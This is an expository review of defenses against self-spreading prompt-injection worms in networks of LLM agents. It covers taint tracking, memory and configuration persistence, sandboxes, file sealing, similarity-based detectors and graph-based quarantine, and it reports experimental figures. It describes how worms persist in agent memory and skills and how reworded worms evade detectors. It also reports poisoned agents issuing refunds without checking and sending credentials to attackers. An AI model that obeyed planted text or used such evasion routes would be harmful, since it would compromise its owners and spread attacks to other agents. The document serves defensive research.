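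Text can influence an agent without appearing in its output. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a poisoned search result makes an agent send its work to a different address, and the outgoing message need not contain any of the poisoned text. Tracking can also fail when an agent saves a note and uses it days later, unless the stored file stays marked as tainted.

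Their tool, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these trails from an agent's logs. To test for hidden influence, it replaces the suspect text with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, NeuroTaint scored 0.93 out of 1 and FIDES scored 0.52 on a measure that penalizes both missed trails and false alarms. This comparison covers only tracing. FIDES can block an action without identifying which text caused it, because it treats every decision made after the planner reads untrusted text as untrusted. NeuroTaint works only after the event, so it could help investigators trace an outbreak but wouldn't stop a worm from moving to the next agent.

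A system also needs rules for removing taint, because a worm's text could persuade a model to remove it. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks risky information across a whole team of agents and doesn't let a model's explanation clear taint. It holds back irreversible actions until the end, then releases each one only if it passes fixed rules that check whether the task requires it and whether its target is authorized.

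SafeFlow still uses models to assign some of the labels, so some attacks get through. Across four benchmarks of planted instructions and harmful requests, it reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. Wrapping the attacks in jailbreaks raised that to between 19% and 32%, depending on the jailbreak. Agents using SafeFlow completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks, 89% to 92% compared with 94% to 97% without a defense. CaMeL offers a firmer guarantee but reduces task completion much more.

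### One email passing through two agents

Suppose an owner asks one agent to summarize the day's email and a second agent to send the summary to the owner's manager. One email contains a worm with instructions to send it to everyone in the address book. With no defense, the first agent may obey the worm or copy it into the summary, and the second may then send it to all the owner's contacts.

The rules in CaMeL, multi-CaMeL and FIDES would stop the worm at different points:

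| Rule | Effect on the worm | Useful task that it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| The first planner never reads the email | The first agent can't save or send anything on the worm's orders | Working through a list of jobs that a colleague emailed |
| The summary stays tainted and travels as data | The second planner never reads it as an order | Letting the second agent act on a customer's request |
| The recipient must come from trusted text | The summary goes only to the manager | Writing to a new address given in the email |
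| The body must also be trusted | No text from the email goes out | Sending the manager the summary |

With the first three rules in place, neither agent adopts the worm, and the owner's summary is still sent. But the summary may contain the worm's text, which could infect the manager's agent if that agent has no such protection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a harmless version of this. An agent correctly booked the hotel its user wanted but also quoted the hotel's reviews, including an attacker's planted recommendation of a different hotel. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. A person can ignore such a recommendation, but an agent reading the same message might act on it.

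The fourth rule closes this gap by forbidding the task the owner asked for, so most owners would probably stop at the third. The third rule still helps the network a good deal, because the worm's text reaches one manager instead of a whole address book. How far it spreads from there depends on whether the manager's agent has the same protection. Even the third rule may fail if an owner doesn't keep the label when text passes between the two agents, because the second planner would mistake the worm's list of recipients for the user's.

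### When taint covers everything

The main objection to tracking taint is that taint only accumulates. If an agent draws on 20 pieces of text and each has a 5% chance of being untrusted, the chance that its output is tainted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that remembers what it reads stays tainted, and it taints every agent that uses its work. Security researchers call this label creep. Eventually, either the tracking software blocks most useful actions or the owner turns it off.

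Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much a better layout can help. They ran simulations without a language model, mostly on tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five or more agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that handled labelled information kept the label permanently. The researchers counted the share of calls that either introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it, because a strict policy might block those calls. They modelled secrecy rather than trust, but a label for untrusted text spreads by the same rule.

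Labels spread least when agents could pass information directly to whichever agent needed it. Sending everything through an orchestrator did worst, because the orchestrator picked up every label that passed through it. With four sensitive calls, that layout raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal. Using more agents and giving the risky tools to only a few of them both helped, but no layout solved the problem.

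A drawback of direct links is that they give each agent infected by a worm more contacts. Gregory and colleagues also treat every link as a security burden, since someone has to monitor it. They suggest sparser networks as a compromise. One random layout with about 70% fewer links than a fully connected team performed nearly as well.

Since layout isn't enough, defenders need ways to use untrusted text without spreading its taint. One is to restrict what the quarantined model can return. In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model about whether an email requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. A worm can't fit in a single bit, so a policy can let the planner read the answer. A second query puts the meeting's details into a variable that goes directly to the calendar. An attacker can still force a false yes and create a bogus meeting. Costa and colleagues left this feature out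 of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't show how many more tasks an agent could complete with it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to confine the taint from untrusted text to a subagent. The subagent can use tools, but the software restricts them once the subagent has read the text. The main agent never sees that text and keeps its full powers.

Software can also remove taint after a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests lighter labels for signed documentation or for code changes from an authenticated maintainer, although a signature doesn't show whether the sender is infected. Costa and colleagues mention marking a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. In a network, a worm that fooled the detector would then travel with a trusted label.

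The remaining option is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the losses from FIDES and CaMeL look smaller when the agent can do this. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that acted freely, but real products often ask users to approve consequential actions. A fairer test would measure how much an agent can do without asking.

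Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner the policies, so it can avoid breaking them, and by letting it request the owner's endorsement of a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without the owner's approval or endorsement, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

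Those figures are for an owner who always answers correctly, and endorsement makes a wrong answer more harmful. Endorsing an email that contains a worm turns the whole text into trusted instructions, including any line the owner overlooked. An owner who approves ten actions separately has ten chances to notice an odd one, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show where the text came from.

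## Protecting the files and memory that agents reload

An owner who wrongly endorses an email puts one task at risk. If the agent then saves the email's text in a file it reloads, every later session is at risk, including those unrelated to the email. Defenders can keep untrusted text out of those files, or keep the files away from a model that can act on them.

### How one message becomes a lasting infection

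In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how long a planted instruction survives in an agent's memory. Their agents encountered malicious web pages during ordinary tasks, then did 20 unrelated tasks. Some agents kept a rolling record that dropped its oldest entries as it filled up. Ordinary injections were eventually dropped, but an instruction designed to renew itself was still there at the end. Other agents stored memories in a database and retrieved the most relevant ones for each task. After 300 rounds of exposure, about 23 of every 50 retrieved memories were malicious.

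Summarizing helped more. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when agents stored their raw history, but in roughly 15% or less when they stored only reflections or lessons drawn from it. Yang and colleagues don't accept this as a defense, because an agent that obeys an attacker 15% of the time is still compromised. The reduction could matter more in a network. If each infected agent contacted five others and the worm took hold in 15% of them, it would die out because each infected agent would infect fewer than one other on average. But these experiments used single agents and didn't measure spread, and Zha and Wang have optimized worm text to survive summarizing.

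Three defenses written into the prompt left the attack's success rate above 60%. One told the agent to ignore instructions inside marked web content, but the prompt placed retrieved memories outside the marks. An instruction already in memory therefore looked like the agent's own knowledge when it was retrieved.

Models readily act on false information planted in their memory. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw with a live email account and a payment account in test mode, and gave it requests that could cause harm. Across four models, the agent went ahead without checking about 25% of the time. After the researchers planted false information in its memory or conversation, the rate rose to 74%. In one case, the agent normally asked before refunding a batch of customers, but stopped asking once its memory described such refunds as routine.

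Zha and Wang found that models obeyed a worm more often when the software loaded the file containing it into the user's turn rather than the system prompt. They suggest that models treat the user's turn as a direct order and give extra weight to whatever they read last. The task list that an agent checks on a timer is often loaded into the user's turn. Locking only the identity file would leave this list exposed, and the list is harder to lock because the agent has to keep changing it.

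Persistence raises the reproduction number by giving each infected agent more time to infect others. An agent that infects 0.4 others per session on average will infect four over ten sessions. If the infection ends with the first session, the reproduction number is 0.4 and the outbreak shrinks, even though the agent is just as easy to fool.

### Shell limits and silent carriers

OpenClaw already includes controls that work outside the model, and Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds against AgentWorm. The first lets an owner turn off the shell or allow only listed commands. In this test, the list had six commands that read files or report simple facts such as the date. The second is a sandbox that runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the agent's configuration when the session ends.

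The researchers tested each setting on four models with every combination of route and payload, for 180 trials per setting. All the payloads used commands that were not on the permitted list, so turning off the shell had the same effect as restricting it to that list.

| Setting | Persisted | Ran | Spread | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Shell limits | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
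| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shell limits protect less well than a sandbox, although the two look equally good in the last column, which leaves out worms that spread without running their payload. OpenClaw agents edit files with a separate tool that the shell limits don't cover, so a worm could still write itself into the configuration file and tell the agent to pass it on. If each infected agent reaches five others, shell limits reduce how many of them become spreaders only from 3.8 to 3.5.

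Shell limits therefore turn infected agents into silent carriers, which keep sending the worm to agents whose owners may have set no limits. A carrier can also become dangerous to its own owner. Zhang and colleagues point out that the payload would run again if the owner relaxed the limits, and that the limits would never have blocked a payload that needed no shell command. The limits may still be worthwhile for an owner who cares only about their own machine, but they do almost nothing to help an operator stop an outbreak.

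### What a sandbox guarantees

The sandbox stopped persistence because the model's edits went to a temporary copy of its configuration file. The model could still be fooled into making them, but the real file never changed. Zhang and colleagues call this a structural guarantee and say that more trials wouldn't have changed the result. The guarantee holds as long as nothing escapes the container and the container cannot save changes to the real files.

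The finding of zero spread is less general because the trials checked for spread only after the conversation that infected the agent had ended. Zha and Wang's permission test showed that an agent that can't write files can still pass on a worm before its session ends. A sandbox may therefore limit an infection to one session without preventing it. That helps a lot if the agent starts afresh with every request, but less if it spends all day in the same busy channel.

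Few operators turn the sandbox on. One drawback is that the agent loses its changes at the end of each session, so it can't learn anything from one day to the next.

### What an agent loses when its files are locked

People use agents like OpenClaw partly because they remember things, such as a client's new address or how the owner likes reports laid out. Wang and colleagues measured how protecting an agent's files affects this ability. They wrote two matched sets of requests, one asking the agent to save something malicious and the other something legitimate, such as a refund policy. They then instructed the agent to be careful about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval.

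| Model | Malicious updates saved, before → after | Legitimate updates saved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

On average, the protected agents saved 5% of the malicious updates and about 6% of the legitimate ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Fewer legitimate updates may be lost in practice, because an owner could approve some of those the agent held back. But the owner would have to judge every update, and would see many harmless ones before a malicious one.

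This protection was only an instruction to the model, and a persuasive worm might convince the agent to ignore it. Persuasion doesn't work on a lock in the operating system, but the lock also can't reliably separate good updates from bad. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested several such locks on an agent's memory file. Some locks missed some of the ways to change the file, and those that covered every way tested also blocked legitimate changes.

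A fooled agent and a healthy one can make exactly the same request, with the same program asking to make the same kind of change to the same file. A lock that checks only the request must allow both or refuse both. Chen and colleagues suggest adding other conditions, such as having a trusted program make all updates or allowing updates only at set times.

Neither experiment solves the problem of attacks through skills. Wang and colleagues left skills out of their file protection because an attack through a skill doesn't need to edit the memory or identity files. A skill can also contain a script that runs on the computer without the model reading it. Since skills were AgentWorm's most successful route, file protection that excludes the skills folder would miss much of the danger.

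### How RTW-A treats different files

RTW-A is a defense that Zha and Wang designed specifically for worms that live in files. It gives the lock the information that an ordinary file lock lacks, namely where a file's text came from and what the model could do after reading it. Its purpose is to prevent this sequence:

1. Someone writes tainted text to a file.
2. The software later loads that file into the model, which Zha and Wang call an exposed read.
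3. The model then takes a high-risk action.

High-risk actions are those that could preserve the tainted text, spread it or carry out the instructions in it. They include sending messages to other agents, running shell commands, changing permissions, and writing to any file that the software loads automatically. Checks that return only an error code don't count as exposed reads, so agents can still compile and validate tainted files.

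Breaking any one of the three steps is enough, and Zha and Wang choose whichever break should disrupt the agent least for each kind of text:

| Kind of text | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | The agent can never change them |
| Ordinary working files | The agent can write them, but can't load a tainted one while it has high-risk powers |
| Notes for the current task | The agent can write them for a limited time, after which they expire |
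| Long-term memory | The agent can propose an entry, but software decides whether to accept it |
| Messages, emails and web pages | The agent can read them, but then loses its high-risk powers |

Under the first rule, **sealed configuration**, only a trusted update from outside the running agent, such as one signed by an administrator, can change the sealed files. This would have blocked AgentWorm's method of persistence, which was storing itself in the agent's file of operating rules. It also means that an owner can't change those rules by asking the agent in a chat.

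Sealing long-term memory would stop the agent from learning, so RTW-A uses **typed memory promotion**. The agent's notes and summaries go into a store of candidates that the software never loads automatically. The model can't approve its own candidates, and a candidate moves to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, applies to a permitted scope, carries little authority and expires within the set limit. "The owner prefers morning meetings" could pass as an entry in a preferences field. "Send these setup steps to anyone who joins the channel" would fail, because the format has no field for future instructions or communication rules.

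The last rule, **capability attenuation**, covers outside text that was never in the agent's files. A model that has read such text counts as contaminated. It can still summarize, classify and write ordinary files, but the software marks those files as tainted. Each high-risk action is denied or needs approval until the agent's context is cleared or a check outside the model removes the taint.

Suppose an agent reads a worm in a chat message and believes it. The agent tries to add the worm to its configuration, but the file is sealed. It writes the worm in a note, but the note stays among the candidates. It saves the worm in a working file, but the next session can load that file only by giving up its high-risk powers. When the agent tries to forward the message, the software refuses or asks the owner.

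### The theorem and its proof

Zha and Wang state in their No Persistent Worm Propagation theorem that attacker-controlled text can't complete the sequence of tainted write, exposed read and high-risk action, however many agents or files it passes through. They assume that the software checks every exposed read and high-risk action, that taint labels last across sessions, and that contaminated models lose their high-risk powers.

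The proof has two cases. In the first, the text reaches the model from a previously written file. The file is tainted, so the software refuses to load it while the model has high-risk powers, and the sequence stops at the second step. In the second case, the text comes directly from outside. The model reads it and becomes contaminated, so the software blocks any high-risk action and the sequence stops at the third step.

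A worm can't escape by moving from one file to another, because everything a contaminated model writes is also tainted. Any model that loads one of those files becomes contaminated too.

This argument is sound, but its conclusion does not go far beyond its assumptions. If the software refuses every dangerous step, no dangerous step will happen. How much RTW-A protects a real agent depends on whether someone can build software that meets those assumptions and leaves the agent useful.

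### Whether the assumptions hold

The most demanding assumption is **complete mediation**, which means that no exposed read or high-risk action can bypass the checking software. An agent with a shell can open a file in many ways, and any command that prints the file puts its contents into the model's context. Scripts inside skills can also read files and send data. Zha and Wang acknowledge that an agent with unmanaged access to its files would need extra enforcement from the operating system or a container. The locks that Chen and colleagues tested show how easily such enforcement can miss a route. RTW-A therefore probably needs an underlying sandbox that lets approved updates through.

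Labels must also stay with the file itself, since a label attached only to its name would be lost when someone renamed the file. Someone must restore clean memory before an owner seals a configuration file, because sealing a file that already contains a worm protects the worm.

**Conservative taint**, the rule that reading anything untrusted contaminates the model, is easier to implement but restricts agents more. An agent in a shared channel reads untrusted messages all day, and because answering another agent is a high-risk action, the rule would hardly ever let it reply. Label creep is therefore particularly severe for agents whose main job is to talk to one another.

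RTW-A lets someone approve a high-risk action that the software would otherwise deny. But the proof relies on the software denying these actions, so an owner who approves the wrong message completes the sequence that the theorem rules out. Operators who let an agent send more messages this way lose the full guarantee, and the published results don't show how much protection is lost as the agent sends more.

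Once a memory entry passes the checks for promotion, RTW-A treats it as clean, so the theorem doesn't protect against mistakes in those checks. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a general weakness of filters that examine memories as the agent saves them. Such a filter can compare a new entry with older ones, but it has no access to later entries or to the task that will bring them together. An attacker could therefore split a harmful instruction across several entries that each look innocent on their own.

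RTW-A's fixed formats should make this harder, because each piece would have to pass as an ordinary fact. False facts could still get through if the list of permitted sources were too broad. Wang and colleagues planted an attacker's web address in the owner's profile as a backup location, and the agent later sent credentials there. An entry like that might fit a format for contact details. It would harm the owner but not necessarily help a worm, which usually also needs an instruction to pass itself on. Promotion is probably better at stopping worms from spreading than at keeping an agent's memory accurate.

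### How far Zha and Wang tested it

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of the three frameworks they attacked. They report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, and that agents could still handle users' requests, read files, update their memory and send authorized messages. They publish no success rates, delay measurements or usefulness scores, and they are withholding the patches and policy tables until they finish coordinating with the frameworks' maintainers. They also don't describe any attacks designed with knowledge of the defense, although the theorem would cover those too if its assumptions held.

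For an agent that doesn't need to remember anything between sessions, the sandbox is the better choice for now because it is simpler and has been tested in published trials. The argument for RTW-A depends on agents that do need to remember, and Wang and colleagues' matched requests would be a good way to test it. To improve on their file protection, RTW-A would have to accept far more than 6% of the legitimate updates without accepting more than about 5% of the malicious ones.

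## Detecting worms by comparing an agent's inputs with its outputs

Sandboxes, sealed files and taint labels protect only the agents whose owners install them, and the operator of a large network can't expect every owner to do so. People who take the third position therefore assume that some agents will catch a worm, and try to find them before each one infects many more.

Every worm has to get from what an agent reads into what it sends, so an outgoing message that closely resembles one of the agent's inputs may be a sign of replication, whatever the payload. Looking for the payload itself won't find every infected agent, because payloads vary and a silent carrier doesn't run one. Looking for known wording isn't much better, because worm prompts are what Brodt and colleagues call polymorphic, meaning that many different texts can do the same job.

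### How Morris II spread by email

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented both the Morris II worm and a detector that compares an agent's inputs with its outputs. The worm targeted email assistants that store incoming mail in a database. When the user asks for a draft, the assistant finds the most relevant stored emails and gives them to the model along with the request.

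A Morris II email stays in the database until the software retrieves it. The model then reads the email's instructions to copy the worm into the draft and add private information from the other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and becomes infected too.

Cohen and colleagues tested the Morris II worm on the mailboxes of 20 employees from the public Enron archive, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the software retrieved 20 emails at a time, the worm copied itself and leaked data in about one in five replies. In a separate test that assumed the software always retrieved the worm, it kept working more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop. AgentWorm's direct messages lost their effect much sooner because agents reworded them. Morris II requires an exact copy, which makes it durable but also easy to spot.

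### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues named their detector the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It runs after the model has written a draft and before the user sends it:

1. The software compares the draft with each email that the model received.
2. It scores each pair on three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts matching runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and METEOR also accepts some variations in wording.
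3. It keeps the highest score on each measure, and a simple statistical classifier combines them into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If that number reaches a threshold, the software warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 replies, half of them written with the worm among the retrieved emails. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught every worm in the test set and flagged 2.8% of the harmless replies. With an adjusted threshold, it still caught every worm but flagged only 1.5% of the harmless replies. METEOR alone did slightly better, at 1.2%.

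Cohen and colleagues considered having a second model judge each message, but thought this would be slow and expensive. The Virtual Donkey makes no extra model calls, so they expected it to add very little delay, though they published no timings in 2024. A second-hand summary on the website Starlog gives a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds for a later version.

They also tried the classifier on worms and emails that it hadn't seen in training:

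| Test | Worms caught at 0.5 | False alarms at 0.5 | False alarms if it must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm and archive | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: a cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Payload: a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Twenty other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

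At the default threshold, the detector performed well on new payloads and jailbreaks, as its design would suggest. It did noticeably worse on a different set of emails, so an operator would probably need to retrain it on local mail. The last column shows how much the perfect score depended on familiar examples. Catching the final 0.7% of the phishing worms would mean flagging most of the harmless mail.

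### What a 1.5% false alarm rate means in practice

Agents in a hypothetical network send a million messages a day, 100 of which carry a worm. A detector that catches every worm and flags 1.5% of the other messages would raise 100 correct alarms and about 15,000 false ones a day, so only one alarm in 151 would be real. If checking an alarm takes a minute, the operator would need about 31 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

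The proportion of alarms that are real rises as the outbreak grows, and would reach about 40% at 10,000 worm messages a day. But the third position depends on detecting outbreaks early, when the alarms are least informative.

At the same error rate, an individual owner's agent that sends 20 messages a day would raise a false alarm about every three days. That is tolerable for the owner, although they may get used to dismissing alarms.

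An operator could do better by counting alarms per agent. If each agent sends 20 messages a day, the network has 50,000 agents. A healthy agent has about a 0.3% chance of raising three or more alarms in a day. An infected agent that copies the worm into one message in five, as Morris II did, has about an 83% chance. The 100 worm messages would come from about 25 infected agents. Flagging every agent with three or more alarms in a day would therefore produce a manageable list of about 21 infected agents and roughly 160 healthy ones. But the infected agents would already have sent several copies each. The calculation also assumes that false alarms fall at random, when in reality they would fall mostly on agents whose work involves a lot of copying.

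### Quoting and forwarding look like replication

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) measured how much legitimate copying reduces the accuracy of DonkeyRail, the later public version of the guardrail. Xiao gave the models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol 192 harmless requests each, split equally between acknowledging a message, paraphrasing a record, quoting a record exactly and reusing a record as a template.

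At the default threshold, the guardrail flagged none of the 96 acknowledgements and 4 of the 96 paraphrases, but 85 of the 96 quotations and 79 of the 96 template replies. It flagged every quotation and template reply that reproduced the requested text in full. The user had asked for those copies, but the guardrail compares only the retrieved records and the reply, so the request did not affect the score.

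Half of Xiao's requests called for copying, so the overall false alarm rate of 44% isn't an estimate for a real mailbox. But it suggests that the 1.5% rate depends on how people use their assistants. An agent that drafts original replies might stay near 1.5%, while one that forwards documents or fills in standard letters could trigger an alarm with most of its messages.

Xiao points out that a detector given only the text can't distinguish an authorized copy from an identical unauthorized one, so it will misclassify one of them. Better scoring can't remove this limit, which resembles the one file locks have. The detector also needs the policy, which is the kind of information that CaMeL and FIDES keep outside the model.

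### Rewritten worms and worms behind links

A worm can also avoid resembling its source. Xiao tested this with a harmless instruction to do a small sum with a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each agent in the chain received a new ticket, so it couldn't get the sum right by copying an earlier answer. Xiao called a message functional only if the next two agents both did the sum correctly.

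Of 72 versions of the instruction, some reworded or rearranged, 19 produced functional messages on Luna and none did on Sol. The guardrail caught 11 of the 19 (58%), and one of the messages it missed scored just 0.013. With so few cases, the detection rate is imprecise, and Xiao's interval runs from 35% to 77%. All the versions shared one underlying task, so the result may not carry over to other worms.

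Tuning the threshold didn't solve the problem. Xiao raised it until none of 192 practice replies from Luna set off an alarm. The guardrail then caught only 1 of the 19 functional messages and still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies built from new templates.

These results are so much worse than the original ones partly because the two tests measured different things. In the stored test data for DonkeyRail, the labels match exactly whether a reply contains a fixed phrase from the worm. The guardrail is very good at finding copied text, and those labels rewarded it for that. Xiao's labels depend on what the next agents did. (Xiao also found a calculation error in the rates published with DonkeyRail. It made little difference to the main version, whose false alarm rate at the default threshold falls from 2.2% to 1.9%.)

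The faster a worm spreads, the more each missed message matters. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later, peer-reviewed version of the Morris II work, reports that each infected email client infected 20 others within one to three days. If every client ran a detector and every alarm stopped a message, the detector would have to catch more than 95% of those infections to bring the reproduction number below one. The 99.3% detection rate for phishing worms would reduce it to about 0.14. The 93.6% rate on Clinton's emails would leave it at about 1.3, and the 58% rate on Xiao's rewritten instructions would leave it at more than 8.

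Even that calculation overstates how well the detector works against rewritten worms. A version that escapes detection once will probably escape again at the next agent, which runs the same detector. The outbreak would then consist mostly of versions that the detector misses, and these would spread almost as fast as they would without it.

Links cause a similar difficulty because an agent that spreads AgentWorm through a web page or a skill sends only a web address or package name, so its message may share few words with the page it read. A detector could look for the same address or name in an agent's inputs and outputs, which would match exactly however the rest of the message was worded. But it would also match every useful link that one agent recommends to another.

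Persistent memory further complicates the comparison. The Virtual Donkey compares a draft with the emails supplied for it, which suits an assistant whose mail database holds the worm. But an OpenClaw agent may have read the worm weeks ago and still have it in a configuration file. A detector for such an agent would have to compare each message with all the files the software reloads, including the owner's instructions and standard wording.

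### Comparing meaning instead of words

A detector can look for rewritten copies of a worm by comparing the meanings of an agent's inputs and outputs. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) gives some reason for caution about using text similarity to detect attacks. The researchers planted material online that led research agents to promote a chosen product or organization in their reports. Poisoned and clean reports on the same question were more alike in meaning than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, so a low similarity score couldn't identify the poisoned ones.

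This test compared outputs with other outputs and didn't involve worms, but it shows how little a small planted passage can change the overall meaning of a long text. A short worm inside a long, otherwise original email could go unnoticed for the same reason. Comparing the texts passage by passage should help. A detector that compares meaning would probably catch more worms but also flag faithful summaries and paraphrases, because they have the same meaning as their sources. The guardrail currently lets most paraphrases through.

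A detector might work better if it ignored general similarity and looked for a request to pass the text on that appears, in any wording, in both what the agent read and what it sent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that worms in their chain survived only if they contained a clear instruction for each agent to pass them on. The detector would need a language model to recognize such requests, which would bring back the expense that Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid and expose another model to the worm's text.

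### Watching several agents and following lineage

A single copied message is weak evidence of a worm. The evidence is stronger if the agent that receives the message then copies the same passage to others. With a 1.5% false alarm rate at each step, two false alarms in a row would occur about 225 times per million messages if they were independent. The actual rate would be higher, because agents often forward an announcement that has already been forwarded. Waiting for the second step also gives the worm time to infect another generation, which in Cohen's email network could mean 20 more clients for each one already infected.

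This comparison requires access to messages from many agents. A company can arrange that for its own agents, but separate owners may not want to share their messages. Some detectors instead use the pattern of connections between agents.

Tracking a message's lineage does not depend on its wording. If software outside the model records which inputs went into each message, an operator can see that messages from several agents descend from one email, even if they share no sentences. The record has to persist when content is stored, so it would need something like the taint labels that Zha and Wang attach to files. The record could also connect a link to the page it opens, and to the messages that agents wrote after reading that page.

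A popular announcement spreads through copies and variations just as a worm does, so messages that share an origin aren't necessarily infected. An operator could reduce false alarms by registering official announcements in advance and investigating only unregistered texts that keep spreading. However, an infected agent with permission to register announcements could register the worm's text and avoid investigation.

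## Isolating infected agents and restoring clean memory

Once a detector has flagged agents as infected, the operator has to stop them infecting others and then get them working again without the worm. Blocking an agent's messages can take seconds, but cleaning the agent takes longer because the latest backups may already contain the worm, and it may have left copies outside the agent's own files.

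### What quarantine has to cut off

An agent can pass on a worm through anything that other agents read, so the operator has to block its messages and suspend its write access to shared files, mail databases and task queues. The operator should also cut off its web access, because one AgentWorm payload fetches new instructions from an attacker's address. If an agent with this payload can still browse, the attacker can still control it even when it can't reach any other agent.

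Agents also hold passwords and keys for email, chat and other services. AgentWorm's information-gathering payload read the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep such keys. An attacker who has copied a key can keep using it after the agent is offline, so the operator should cancel the old keys and issue new ones.

Sometimes the operator has to isolate a whole computer. Zhang and colleagues point out that all Hermes Agent sessions on a machine share one personality file, so a worm that writes to it affects every session.

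Unread messages from the suspect should be held, not deleted, because deleting them would destroy evidence and perhaps some legitimate work. Agents that have already read its recent messages become suspects too. If another agent takes over an unfinished task, it should start from the owner's original request, because the suspect's notes may contain the worm. Someone also has to check which steps the suspect completed, or the new agent might pay the same invoice twice.

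False alarms increase the amount of work lost to isolation. In the hypothetical network of 50,000 agents, counting alarms flagged about 21 infected agents and 160 healthy ones a day. If each examination takes two hours, the healthy agents lose 320 hours of work a day. That is tolerable across the whole network, but the loss is much worse if one of the isolated agents is an orchestrator and a whole team has to wait for it. An attacker could also get useful agents isolated by sending them harmless text that triggers the detector.

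### Cutting links with G-Safeguard

Two research groups have automated the choice of which agents to isolate. Both treat a team of agents as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each communication channel.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks the graph of agents after every round of discussion. It converts each agent's statements and messages into embeddings. A graph neural network, which combines information about each agent with information about its neighbors, then estimates how likely each agent is to be under attack. The software removes a flagged agent's outgoing links before the next round, but the agent can still receive messages.

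The researchers made some agents attackers from the start. In the prompt-injection tests, these agents argued for wrong answers to exam-style questions. In the other tests, the attack came through the attackers' tools or through false records in their memory. The attack success rate was the share of agents that gave a wrong or harmful response after three rounds. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, without and then with G-Safeguard:

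| Layout | Prompt injection, common-sense questions | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 46% → 28% | 37% → 3% | 18% → 10% |
| Tree | 45% → 32% | 48% → 4% | 19% → 9% |
| Star | 49% → 29% | 40% → 4% | 14% → 11% |
| Random | 54% → 29% | 26% → 3% | 15% → 11% |

With G-Safeguard, 28% to 32% of responses in the prompt-injection column were still wrong. About 29% were already wrong at the start, so G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread.

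The choice of model mattered more than the layout. The researchers had trained G-Safeguard's detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, and it didn't always work on agents running other models. When the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard on than off in all four layouts, and in the chain layout the success rate rose from 21% to 29%. The detector did work on larger teams than it was trained on. After training on teams of eight, it reduced attack success from 51% to 12% among 65 agents.

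In another test with agents playing different roles, G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. That may be good enough for a team of eight, but a large network needs a much lower false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy agent in ten would disconnect about 5,000 agents in a network of 50,000.

### How INFA-Guard treats attackers and their victims

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should distinguish attack agents, which an attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which give a sound answer at first but change it after other agents persuade them.

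They tested whether this distinction matters by letting attack agents act for only one round. When the defense dealt only with the attack agents, final attack success was 30% higher for tool attacks and 11% higher for memory attacks than when it also dealt with the agents they had persuaded. The persuaded agents had kept spreading the harmful content.

INFA-Guard looks at each agent's latest reply, how it differs from the previous one, and the average of all its replies so far. A graph neural network then gives the agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. Since an infection must have come from somewhere, the software checks the scores against the graph:

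- If an agent that looks infected has a flagged neighbor, it keeps the label.
- If it has no flagged neighbor, is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection score isn't rising, the software treats it as a false alarm.
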